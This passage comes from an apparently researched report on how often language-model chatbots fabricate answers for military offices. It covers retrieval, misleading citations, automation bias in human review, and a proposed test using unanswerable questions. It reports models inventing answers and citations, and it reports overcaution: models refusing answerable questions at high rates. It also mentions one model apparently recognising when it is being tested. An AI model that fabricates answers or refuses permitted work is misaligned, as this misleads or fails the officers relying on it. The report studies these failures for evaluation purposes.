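Current products differ even more. In the test by Do Rosario and colleagues, the documents for 18 questions turned out not to contain the answer. Each product got these questions three times, so it had 54 chances to abstain. Gemini's answered 53 times and was wrong in 20 of those answers, OpenAI's answered 12 times and was wrong in 6, and CustomGPT.ai's answered 9 times and was wrong in 3. Gemini's correct answers came from what the model had learned in training. The researchers expect that such guesses would mostly be fabrications on private documents, but they didn't test this.

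In other experiments, retrieval made models abstain more often. In *MuninAI* (2026), a fixed set of five retrieved abstracts raised the abstention rate from 23 to 75 per cent for one Qwen model and from 4 to 50 per cent for another. The models often abstained because the search had failed, including on some questions they had answered correctly without the abstracts. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) gave a model irrelevant passages and told it to answer only from them. The model abstained in all 147 runs, even on questions it could answer from memory.

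Differences in instructions explain some of this conflict. The model that always abstained was given a strict rule, whereas Joren and colleagues used a basic prompt. But instructions can't explain all of it, because OpenAI's and Gemini's products received the same message telling them how to decline, and one answered 12 times while the other answered 53 times. CustomGPT.ai's product received no such message and answered least often. It usually abstained when its search returned nothing. The officer's question might not trigger that response, because a search would find plenty of text about fuel and about waivers.

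Even if retrieval makes a model guess more often when it doesn't know the answer, it can still be worth using. Suppose it cuts the share of questions that the model cannot answer from 50 to 5 per cent, but doubles the share of those questions for which it fabricates an answer, from 45 to 90 per cent. Fabricated answers still fall from 22.5 to 4.5 per cent of all questions. In that case, an army would be wrong to reject retrieval because it makes the model abstain less often.

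The size of the gain depends on what is in the index, however. If an office's files lacked the answers to 20 of every 100 questions, a system that answered such questions as often as Gemini's did could produce almost 20 wrong answers. One that answered them as often as CustomGPT.ai's did would produce about three. (This assumes that no guess is right, which is the worst case.)

Developers can also add a check between the search and the answer. Joren and colleagues combined a model's confidence with a second model's judgement of whether the text was sufficient, and had the system abstain when the combined score was low. Among the questions the system answered, the share it got right rose by 2 to 10 per cent. Training was less successful, as Mistral abstained less often after they trained it on examples in which a fifth of the answers were "I don't know". Google Research's *Unlocking dependable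 responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* describes a product that keeps searching until it has enough text. That would help if the supply regulation were in the index, but not if nobody had loaded it.

### Conflicting passages and misleading citations

Retrieved passages may also contradict each other, for instance when an index holds two editions of a regulation. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) took questions that leading models had answered correctly and introduced flaws, such as two different figures for a company's revenue or a missing name. With a single document, the best model refused for the right reason in 73.0 per cent of the cases that called for refusal, and the best score with several documents was 47.4 per cent. A refusal for the wrong reason counted as a failure, so the models abstained more often than these figures suggest. GPT-4o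 missed only 4.3 per cent of the necessary refusals on single documents, but it refused more than 60 per cent of the questions it should have answered.

*LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found a similar trade-off. Claude Sonnet 4 detected every contradiction in the test and abstained, while many other models relied on one source without comparing it with the rest. But Claude's rate of unnecessary abstention was 26 per cent, compared with 6.5 per cent for GPT-5.

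A single false passage is harder to catch than a contradiction. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) gave small models one passage in which a plausible wrong answer replaced the right one, along with four passages that did not contain the answer. Prompting the models to abstain failed, but the standard was severe. The study counted only abstention as correct, and a model that has never seen the right answer has no way to recognise the wrong one. The officer's chatbot would face the same problem if its index contained a misprinted handbook.

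Wrong answers often come with citations, which are supposed to let users catch such errors. In the test by Do Rosario and colleagues, sources accompanied 98 per cent of CustomGPT.ai's wrong answers and all of Gemini's, excluding the 18 questions with missing answers. OpenAI's product did not expose this information. A source can also contradict the answer it accompanies. Ask Practical Law AI wrote that in one group of US states a court could bar people under domestic-violence restraining orders from buying guns, but it cited an article reporting that the appeals court there had struck down such a ban on possession. Lexis+ AI presented an old rule on vehicle searches as current law and cited the case that had overturned it.

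Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect the software was designed to leave out links to overruled cases, which would hide the evidence for the claims most likely to be false. If a chatbot hid links to superseded regulations in the same way, the officer could see the 500-gallon limit but not the date of the edition it came from.

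## How well human review catches fabrications

Retrieval does not prevent every wrong answer, and the defence documents rely on a person to catch the rest. That person has to suspect that an answer is wrong, have something to check it against, and have time to check. The officer with the fuel waiver can easily search the regulation, but will do so only if something looks doubtful or the office requires a check of every answer.

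Fabrications give readers little reason for doubt. Many ordinary faults are visible, such as garbled text or a stock number with a missing digit. But an invented paragraph number usually looks normal, because language models are best at reproducing the spelling, tone and layout that help readers spot careless work.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well readers notice errors in models' answers. In one part, 122 US adults each read 40 answers with the model's explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. Their estimates separated right from wrong answers with a score of about 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models' own probabilities, which the readers did not see, scored between 0.75 and 0.78. In a second part, longer explanations made readers more confident in the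 answers but no better at judging them. Most of the readers lacked expertise in the subjects, but so does the officer in the example, who asked for that reason. The models tested are now old.

Readers may also trust a system too much to check its output carefully, a tendency called automation bias. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) distinguish two kinds of resulting error in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong output, as when the officer cites the invented paragraph. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no warning. One of their examples is the British Post Office, which wrongly prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters because managers believed faulty accounting software despite substantial evidence against it.

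### The arithmetic of review

Suppose an office receives N outputs, a share e of them contain errors, and its readers catch a share c of those errors. The number that get through is

N × e × (1 − c)

Suppose, for illustration, that a model makes errors in 5 per cent of 1,000 outputs and reviewers catch 80 per cent of them. Reviewers then miss 10 of the 50 errors. If a better model cuts the error rate to 1 per cent, but reviewers come to trust it and catch only 40 per cent of errors, they miss 6 of 10. The better model makes 80 per cent fewer errors, but the number that get past review falls by only 40 per cent.

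The office is still better off with the new model. Even if its readers stopped checking, no more errors would get through than before. But if officers start asking about paragraphs that do not exist and the error rate returns to 5 per cent, readers who still catch only 40 per cent of errors will let 30 through, three times as many as with the old model.

Readers may become less careful as a system improves. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita cite Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, who tested the company's Autopilot in 2016 and wrote that he had become so comfortable with it that he missed exits while absorbed in emails and calls.

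Reviewers also find fewer errors for the same effort as errors become rarer. If each check takes two minutes and 5 per cent of items contain errors, a reader spends about 40 minutes checking for each error present. At 1 per cent, that rises to 3 hours and 20 minutes, and a busy officer could reasonably conclude that the time is better spent elsewhere.

### Measured catch rates

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes an experiment on how people rely on advice in a national security task. About 9,000 adults in nine countries had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

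People with the least background in AI had an estimated 20 per cent chance of switching their answer after advice from the AI. The chance peaked at 25 per cent for people with some background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people with a little knowledge feel they understand AI but do not recognise its limits. However, the measure also counts switches from a wrong answer to a right one. Participants had averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, little better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice.

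Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin measured automation bias more directly. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. When the AI gave wrong advice but the picture showed enough to identify the aircraft, the cadets followed the advice 8.3 per cent of the time and the comparison group 18.2 per cent, after adjustment for practice scores, background in AI and other differences.

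Both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. In the trials the researchers compared, cadets rejected correct advice 229 times and followed wrong advice 20 times. Reviewers can therefore also discard good output, though some participants may have rejected advice because they were confident in their first answer.

The cadets' training may explain their lower rate of automation bias, but the experiment cannot establish this because the cadets volunteered and differed from the public in other ways. Experience does not always help. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites research in which less experienced radiologists seemed more likely to follow an AI system, but also a study in which experienced pilots made more omission errors than inexperienced ones.

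The advice in the aircraft task was also easier to review than a chatbot's answer in one respect, because participants had already made their own identification and wrong advice contradicted it. The officer has no paragraph number in mind to compare with the chatbot's.

*I'm Not Sure, But* (2024) describes a preregistered experiment that is closer to office work. Its 404 participants, recruited online, answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that most people could not answer from memory. One group worked without AI. The others saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, with links to sources. The researchers chose the questions so that four of Copilot's answers were right and four were wrong. All participants could search the internet.

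Without AI, participants reported using their own search for about 93 per cent of the questions and got 74 per cent right. With Copilot's answers in their usual confident form, they used their own search for 19 per cent and got 64 per cent right. They gave the same answer as Copilot 81 per cent of the time. Since half of Copilot's answers were wrong, these averages imply that people caught only about a third of its errors. People who never saw those answers got about two-thirds of the same questions right. (Both estimates are rough, because the published averages come from a statistical model.)

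The table applies these results to the 50 errors in the first example.

| Readers and task | Wrong output accepted | Errors getting through, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| West Point cadets, aircraft | 8% | 4 |
| Comparable public, aircraft | 18% | 9 |
| Illustrative readers | 20% | 10 |
| Online participants, medical answers | About 67% | About 34 |

None of these people were staff officers checking text, so the table cannot give a catch rate for an Army office. It does show that assuming 80 per cent would be optimistic for readers who have no answer of their own and do not have to open the source.

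### Habits that an organisation sets

An organisation can make its people more or less likely to question a machine. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile system's automatic tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures, made easier by an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that the Army's management of Patriot was biased towards the system, while the Navy's management of its Aegis combat system leaned towards human judgement.

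Favouring human judgement over a system's output carries its own risk. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write that the crew had rejected a correct identification by the ship's Aegis system. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita conclude that a "human-in-the-loop" cannot prevent all accidents or errors. Similarly, telling officers to distrust all of a chatbot's output could lead them to discard correct paragraphs as well as invented ones.

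### When the chatbot expresses doubt

The experiment with medical questions also tested whether a warning in the answer helps. Participants who saw some answers that began with a phrase such as "I'm not certain, but I would guess" got 73 per cent of the questions right, compared with 64 per cent for those who saw only confident answers. By the same rough calculation, those who saw the warnings caught nearly half of Copilot's errors. Impersonal wording, such as "It's unclear, but it seems like", had a smaller effect that may have been due to chance.

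The first-person expressions of doubt made participants less willing to use the system in future. Participants who saw them also did no better than the group without AI. That comparison puts Copilot at a disadvantage, however, because the researchers deliberately chose questions that it answered wrongly half the time.

Small differences in wording can greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer 4 per cent of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96 per cent of the time when it began "I am certain it's". The rate was 52 per cent for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 80 per cent for "I'm pretty certain it's", although few writers would intend a difference between them. It was still 68 per cent for "I would answer it's" with no other expression of certainty. The percentages are all multiples of four, which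 suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

A reader who notices doubt in an answer gains little if they cannot resolve it. When Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording of a model's answers to its confidence, readers became better at judging which answers were right, but their own final answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Across these experiments, readers chose the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right in 33 per cent of cases, while the model had been right in 39 per cent of those same cases. An officer with the regulation open is better placed, because they can respond to a warning by searching the text.

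### The standard for intelligence analysts

US intelligence agencies already have a written standard for expressing doubt. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them, set it out in *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. According to the National Intelligence University, the standard arose partly from the flawed 2002 assessment of Iraq's weapons programmes, which used confidence language without explaining it. In 2004 Congress required agencies to evaluate whether their products properly expressed uncertainty, and a 2007 version of the directive put that requirement into practice.

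ODNI asks analysts to state how likely an event is and, separately, how confident they are in the basis for that judgement. An analyst might think an event likely but have little confidence in the assessment because it depends on a single old source. To avoid confusion, ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

The directive also assigns probability ranges to common phrases. "Unlikely" means 20 to 45 per cent, "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent, and "almost certain" means 95 to 99 per cent. A reader who knows the scale does not have to guess which of two similar phrases is stronger.

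The most useful requirement for a reviewer may be that analysts explain why they are uncertain, such as old information or gaps in knowledge. If the officer's chatbot did this reliably, it might report that paragraph 7-4 probably applies but that its only copy of the regulation is last year's edition. The officer would then know what to check, which they could not learn from "I may be wrong."

ODNI also requires analysts to distinguish information from assumptions and judgements. Under the directive, an analyst could guess that a customer was "frustrated", as GPT-5.5 did in Usman's experiment, but would have to label it as a guess.

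Under ODNI's directive, analysts should not avoid difficult judgements merely to reduce the risk of being wrong, so a chatbot that always abstained would also fail to meet the standard. The directive applies to intelligence products, presumably including those drafted with a chatbot's help, but not to every question a staff officer asks. It sets out what analysts should do and does not show that they always do it. Agencies have to evaluate their products against it and train analysts every year.

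### Choosing which outputs to check

Reliable expressions of doubt would help most in an office that cannot check everything, but only if the model's confidence is lower on its wrong answers than on its right ones. Calibration does not guarantee this, since a model that is right 95 per cent of the time would be perfectly calibrated if it stated 95 per cent confidence in every answer.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* reviews how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones and finds that scores for realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. The table shows what such scores could mean for an office with 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and time to check 200. The table assumes that every check succeeds and that confidence follows bell-shaped distributions of equal width for right and wrong answers.

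| How the office chooses 200 outputs | Separation score | Errors found | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.50 | 10 | 40 |
| By a reader's impression | 0.59 | 15 | 35 |
| By model confidence, low end | 0.70 | 22 | 28 |
| By model confidence, high end | 0.85 | 35 | 15 |
| By a perfect signal | 1.00 | 50 | 0 |

With a good confidence signal, readers could find more than twice as many errors as they would by following their own impressions for the same number of hours. But even at the high end, they would still miss 15 errors, all in answers to which the model gave relatively high confidence.

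If the stated confidence is uninformative, the office is in the same position as in the first row. It may do worse, because its readers could make an error of omission by taking the absence of a warning as a sign that an answer is safe. A chatbot that attaches the same warning to every answer doesn't help readers choose what to check either, and they will probably learn to ignore the warning.

### The case for review

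Human review makes an imperfect confidence signal more useful. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* estimates that a model would have to discard more than half of its valid answers to cut its error rate from 25 to 5 per cent. Out of 1,000 answers, 750 would be correct, and more than 375 of those would be lost. If the office instead sends the doubtful answers to a reviewer, the reviewer can confirm the correct ones and pass them on.

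People with sources and enough time do find errors, as Magesh and colleagues did when they graded the legal tools' answers by hand. The participants who researched medical questions without AI also did fairly well, though most had no special knowledge. They did better than those who saw Copilot's answers, which suggests that people with an important question should look in the source before reading the chatbot's reply. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite supporting research, which found that the most effective measures against automation bias promoted independent verification. An office that checked the source first for every question would save little time by using a chatbot.

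Adding a second reviewer could help. If two people each catch 40 per cent of errors independently, 36 per cent get past both, so about 4 of 10 errors would remain instead of 6. The benefit is probably smaller in practice, because a fluent citation that convinces the first reader is likely to convince the second, especially if the second knows that a colleague has approved it.

Review also keeps a person responsible for the decision, as the Army memo requires. An officer who approves fuel for a unit can explain the decision to a commander and correct it if the cited paragraph turns out not to exist. Charnetzki and Pomales suggest asking whether a workflow requires explicit human approval and whether users might lose their skill at tasks they perform with the system. Over time, that loss would make reviewers less able to spot mistakes.

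Reviewers who are responsible for checking outputs also need time to do it. At two minutes each, 1,000 outputs take about 33 hours to check. If an office requires verification without allowing for those hours, people will approve outputs without opening the regulation.

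## How to test for the tendency to fabricate

An office that cannot check every output needs to know in advance when its chatbot is likely to invent an answer. An ordinary reference set doesn't show this well because nearly all its questions have answers. A test team can add questions that have no answer, ask them in several ways, state the penalty for a wrong answer, and repeat each question. These steps don't require access to the model's internals, and published tests already include some of them.

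### Questions with no right answer

The team can count fabrications directly by asking about things that do not exist. No model can know the answers, so the share of questions the model cannot answer (u) is 100 per cent by design. This avoids much of the difficulty of finding out what a model knows.

*AbstentionBench* is a good guide to the kinds of question to include. Researchers at Meta built it from 17 existing datasets, chosen from 82, and three new ones, for a total of more than 35,000 questions. It covers six situations in which a model should abstain: nobody knows the answer, the answer may have changed since the model's training, the question rests on a false premise, the question depends on opinion, a necessary fact is missing, or the user's intention is unclear. One example gives a dog's prescription in milligrams per kilogram and asks for the dose without giving the dog's weight.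 A military version could ask how much fuel a convoy needs without giving the distance.

The researchers made their three new sets by taking mathematics and science problems and removing everything before the final question. A test team could do the same with old planning exercises, and the original exercises would give it an answerable version of every question.

Invented regulations and units take more care because they must be plausible without matching anything real. Someone should search current and superseded regulations for each invented title, and check unit names against historical lists in case a disbanded battalion once had that number. The set should also include questions about paragraphs that don't exist in well-known regulations, because a familiar title may make a model less likely to abstain.

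Each unanswerable question needs an answerable counterpart with nearly the same wording. Otherwise, a system could pass by refusing every question about paragraph numbers. The pairs also expose false denials. "There is no such paragraph" is a good reply when the paragraph is invented, and the team can count it with the abstentions, but it is a wrong answer when the paragraph exists.

### Pressure, stakes and repetition

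The experiments on pressure suggest testing the same questions in at least five situations. The officer can ask neutrally whether a paragraph exists, ask what it says as if it existed, claim that the legal office has confirmed it, demand a one-line reply, or use a form that requires a paragraph number. The team should change one thing at a time and report a fabrication rate for each situation, because an average could hide a very high rate in one of them.

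The highest of several results tends to overstate the true rate, however. Suppose a team asks 100 questions in each of the five situations, the true rate is 15 per cent in all of them, and chance affects each result independently. The highest result would then average about 19 per cent. A team should therefore retest the situation with the worst result, using new questions, before drawing conclusions.

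Telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer (L) lets a test team see whether it abstains more when the penalty is higher. The team could use the same four penalties as Kalai and colleagues (L = 0, 1, 3 and 9). They presented these to the models as partial credit for abstaining, which is simpler to understand, and a small check suggested that models respond similarly to either wording. As the penalty rises, a good system should answer fewer questions, and less than 1/(1 + L) of its answers should be wrong. All four models in their experiment exceeded that limit at L = 3 and L = 9.

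The run with no penalty also helps identify wrongful abstentions. If a system usually gets a question right when wrong answers carry no penalty, it can probably answer that question, so abstaining on it under ordinary instructions is wrongful. This is only an estimate, since a different wording might produce more answers. The main results should still come from prompts that don't mention a penalty, because officers seldom mention one.

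Opinions differ on how much repetition a test needs. Jackson and colleagues ran their 6,000 questions once per model, after finding that the overall score hardly changed when they repeated the test ten times with a sample of models. A single run is sensible for ranking models, because changes in individual answers cancel out, but those changes still matter to an officer who asks a question once and acts on the reply.

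Suppose one system has a 10 per cent chance of fabricating each time it receives any unanswerable question, while another always fabricates on a tenth of the questions and never on the rest. Their fabrication rates are equal, but if each question were asked ten times, the first would fabricate at least once on 65 per cent of the questions (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and the second on only 10 per cent. An officer could often expose the first system's fabrications by asking again, whereas the second system would fabricate again.

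### Measures and a worked example

The two main measures apply to different groups of questions:

fabrication rate = false answers to unanswerable questions ÷ all unanswerable questions

wrongful abstention rate = abstentions on questions the system can answer ÷ all questions it can answer

Two others require the system to state a probability, p, that each answer is right. The Brier score averages the squared penalty described earlier over all n answers, with o as the outcome (1 or 0):

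Brier score = Σ(p − o)²/n

Lower is better. For the calibration error, the team groups answers with similar stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share right in each group, and averages the gaps:

calibration error = Σ(n_g/n) × |average confidence in group g − share right in group g|

Here n_g is the number of answers in group g. The grouping matters because a system can be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones and still have an average confidence that matches its overall share of right answers.

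In the invented example below, three systems receive 100 answerable questions, with the relevant regulation in the prompt, and 100 unanswerable ones. X and Z state 95 per cent confidence in every answer. Y states 95 per cent confidence in 75 answers, of which 72 are right, and 50 per cent in 30 answers, of which 16 are right. The last four rows assume that only a tenth of field questions are unanswerable.

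| Measure | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable: right, wrong, abstained | 95, 3, 2 | 88, 2, 10 | 20, 0, 80 |
| Unanswerable: fabricated, abstained | 80, 20 | 15, 85 | 1, 99 |
| Fabrication rate | 80% | 15% | 1% |
| Wrongful abstention rate | 2% | 10% | 80% |
| Brier score | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Calibration error | 42 points | 2 points | 0 points |
| Share of test questions answered | 89% | 52.5% | 10.5% |
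| Error rate on the test | 41.5% | 8.5% | 0.5% |
| Expected error rate in the field | 10.7% | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| Field score per 100 questions, L = 1 | 75 | 76 | 18 |
| Field score per 100 questions, L = 3 | 53 | 69 | 18 |
| Field score per 100 questions, L = 9 | −11 | 50 | 17 |

An ordinary reference set would contain only the answerable questions, and X would rank first on accuracy, at 95 per cent. Z has the lowest fabrication rate, error rate, Brier score and calibration error, but it refuses four out of five questions it could answer. Its confidence figures look good because it answers only the questions that are easiest for it. A team can reduce this distortion by asking for a probability on every question, including those the system declines to answer.

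Plotting the error rate against the share of questions answered gives a fairer comparison. Y has two points on this graph. If a designer allows only answers with a stated confidence of 95 per cent, Y answers 37.5 per cent of the test questions with an error rate of 1.5 per cent. If the designer allows all its answers, the figures are 52.5 and 8.5 per cent. If Y gave only 21 of these 95 per cent answers, as few as Z gives, its expected error rate would be about 0.4 per cent, close to Z's 0.5. Z's lower error rate therefore comes from answering fewer questions, not from better judgement. X has only one point because its stated confidence is the same for every answer, so a designer cannot filter them.

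The field rows use a simple formula, in which m is the share of field questions that are unanswerable and s is the error rate on answerable ones:

field error rate = m × fabrication rate + (1 − m) × s

An office that expects more or fewer unanswerable questions can change m without running a new test. On these figures, Z is better than Y only if the harm from one wrong answer outweighs the good from about 19 right ones. A few military uses may meet that condition, but an ordinary search would be cheaper for most of them.

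The fabrication rate is uncertain. With 15 fabrications in 100 unanswerable questions, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 9 to 23 per cent. A perfect result is more informative here than on a reference set, because the system needed to abstain on every question. By the rule of three, no fabrications in 300 unanswerable questions puts an upper limit of about 1 per cent on the fabrication rate itself.

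### AbstentionBench and reasoning models

*AbstentionBench* uses three measures. Recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. It equals one minus the fabrication rate if every other reply to those questions counts as a fabrication. Precision is the share of abstentions that were appropriate. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). In the invented example, Z has the highest recall, at 99 per cent, but only 55 per cent of its abstentions are appropriate. Its F1 is 0.71, compared with 0.87 for Y and 0.33 for X. *AbstentionBench* concentrates on recall because precision was generally high among the models tested. A buyer shouldn't assume that precision is also high for a system whose supplier has trained it to abstain.

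They tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025, and recall varied greatly between datasets. It was nearly perfect on one set of questions that nobody knows the answer to and close to zero on a set of medical cases with missing details. Larger versions of Llama were barely better at abstaining than the 8-billion-parameter version.

The most surprising result is that reasoning training reduced abstention by 24 per cent on average. The researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, so each pair differed mainly in this training. Abstention fell even on mathematics, where the training had improved accuracy. When a problem was missing a number, the models often made one up and solved the problem. Letting one of them reason for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512 raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or fell.

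The reasoning text often expressed doubts that were missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones. The most likely explanation is that training rewarded correct final answers, which fits the training experiments described earlier. Across models saved after each stage of training, abstention generally improved in the earlier stages, then fell after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. However, changing the amount of reasoning in OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

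These models are old, and the pattern doesn't hold for every newer model. Gemini 4 Argon, which Google built for sustained reasoning, has one of the lowest hallucination rates on record. The finding is still a reason to test the exact reasoning setting an office will use.

A language model graded the replies and agreed with human labels 88 per cent of the time. Errors of this size make models look more alike than they are. If the grader mislabels 12 per cent of abstentions as answers and 12 per cent of answers as abstentions, a model that abstains on 10 per cent of questions will appear to abstain on about 20 per cent, and one that abstains on 90 per cent will appear to abstain on about 80 per cent.

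The researchers also wrote a system prompt that described when to abstain. The prompt improved abstention with little loss of precision, but they doubt it made the models better at reasoning about uncertainty.

### AA-Omniscience in late 2026

*AA-Omniscience* measures what models do when they lack an answer that exists. Its main score, on a scale from −100 to 100, is

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect)/all questions

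This is a penalty of L = 1, and abstentions and partial answers score zero. A model that refused every question would therefore score zero, which would have put it fourth of 36 when the test came out in November 2025. The most cautious real model still attempted 42 per cent of the questions. Jackson and colleagues suggest a smaller penalty as a possible remedy.

The current version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, and its scores are not directly comparable with those from the original 6,000. At the start of November 2026, Artificial Analysis gave the highest net score to Gemini 4 Carbon, with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate model, with 46. Gemini 4 Argon, which had the lowest hallucination rate, was not in the top three. Tom's Hardware's *Google Gemini 4 Argon* gives figures from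 the original questions for Argon and GPT-6 Astra. In the table, "about" marks values calculated from the published ones.

| Model | Version | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Current | About 59% | 11% | About 5% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Current | 68% | About 69% | About 22% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Original | 51% | 15% | About 7% | About 44 |
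| GPT-6 Astra | Original | 63% | 51% | About 19% | About 44 |

Fable is right more often than Carbon but gives over four times as many wrong answers. Argon and Astra have almost the same net score but behave very differently. At L = 3, Argon would score about 29 and Astra about 6, while at L = 0 Astra would lead by 12 points, so no single score can serve two buyers who disagree about how heavily to penalise errors. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* gives Astra's hallucination rate as 54 per cent, which would change these results little.

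Earlier in the year, too, one model was the most accurate and another fabricated least. In April, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5.5 first for accuracy and Grok 4.20 first for its low hallucination rate. In August, it ranked Claude Fable 5 first for accuracy, at 65 per cent, while MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1 per cent. MiniCPM5-1B has only about a billion parameters, judging by its name. It probably answered few questions correctly and declined nearly all the others, much as Z does.

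Headlines can mix up these measures. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon the least likely to hallucinate, although it had the best net score but only the second-lowest hallucination rate.

Jackson and colleagues used a single instruction throughout that encouraged models to admit ignorance, so the results describe one fairly favourable situation. The results also vary by subject. In the original test, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law and software, Grok 4 in health and science, and GPT-5.1 in business. The 42 topics do not include Army regulations, so a military buyer could use the scores to shortlist models but would have to test them on its own material.

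### The argument for requiring such a test

The case for making this test a condition of acceptance has three premises:

1. Fabrication varies with the conditions of use.
2. Reference sets sample few of those conditions.
3. Retrieval, human review and better models leave some fabrications in place.

If they are true, an error rate from a reference set is weak evidence about performance in the field.

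Fabrication varies greatly with the test conditions in some models and little in others. An army could buy a steady model, such as Claude Opus 4.8 in Usman's test with social-media posts, but it can tell which models are steady only by varying the conditions. GPT-5.5 looked almost as safe in that test until Usman gave it a form with required fields.

The best objection to this argument is that reference sets could sample more conditions if teams drew their questions from real use, which includes false premises and badly designed forms. Where an office has real questions, they are better evidence than invented ones. But a new system has no record of use, and the users of an old one may have learned not to ask it certain things. Someone would also have to establish which recorded questions had no answer. A reference set that addressed these problems would contain most of what the proposed test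 contains.

The fabrications that remain after retrieval and review may be too few to matter. Suppose an office receives 1,000 outputs, retrieval keeps errors to 2 per cent, and readers catch a third of those errors, roughly as in the medical experiment. About 13 errors would get through. An office drafting newsletters could accept that and skip most of the test, but one approving fuel or ammunition might not, and more errors would get through there if its index lacked some of the answers.

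The conclusion also assumes that the field differs from the reference set, an assumption missing from the list. The extra work adds little for a narrow tool where the two match. Weak evidence is still useful, because a high error rate is enough to reject a system. The proposed test has a similar limit, because a system that passes in five situations may fail in a sixth.

### Cost, suppliers and updates

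A test with 100 pairs of questions, five situations and ten runs needs 10,000 replies. Four penalty levels with ten runs each add 8,000. The experiment by Kalai and colleagues cost about a cent per reply, based on a rough count of its model calls. Even at ten times that price, 18,000 replies would cost about $1,800. People's time is likely to be the larger expense. If each pair takes half an hour to write and check, the questions take 50 hours, and reading a sample of the grading adds to that.

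Suppliers control how they train commercial models, so an army that finds a high fabrication rate usually cannot retrain the model to correct it. It can choose another model, change the system prompt or add "insufficient evidence" as an option on a form, and then run the test again. A published requirement would give suppliers a reason to change their training. Some might train on the test questions, so a team should keep its questions private and replace them regularly.

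Updates are a harder problem, as the Department of Defense acknowledges in its guidebook. A newer model may not fabricate less. Google released Carbon after Argon, yet Carbon's hallucination rate on the current test is 11 per cent, compared with Argon's 4. A team could run a shorter test on each new version, using 100 unanswerable questions in the worst situation. That would usually reveal a rise in the fabrication rate from 15 to 30 per cent, but probably not a rise to 20.

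Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi writes that Argon recognises tests much more often, and that the effects of this are unclear.

### What existing procedures allow

Much of this fits existing defence procedures without new policy. The calibration item in CDAO's toolkit covers the Brier score and the calibration error. A team that picks SQuAD from the toolkit's list can use the second version, which is also part of *AbstentionBench*. The Army memo allows for repeated questions, and the hazard analysis can include "there is no such paragraph" as an approved answer.

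The guidebook covers situations with added pressure in its discussion of worst-case behaviour. A team can choose realistic situations using the concept of employment, which describes how people will use the system. The guidebook encourages testers to help shape this concept from early on.

The Department also wants test teams to help make requirements testable. A requirement that a chatbot "should not hallucinate" is not testable, but a requirement could instead limit fabrication to 10 per cent of unanswerable questions in every situation, and wrongful abstention to 15 per cent of answerable ones. The second limit would exclude a system like Z. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the true fabrication rate is below 10 per cent, a team could find at most 4 fabrications in 100 unanswerable questions.

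These percentages are only examples, and the five defence documents do not set any. Someone has to decide how many useful answers one invented paragraph outweighs, and the office that will act on the answers is better placed to do so than the test team or the supplier. The office may also need a contract that requires the supplier to announce new versions and keep the old one available until the test team has tested its replacement.
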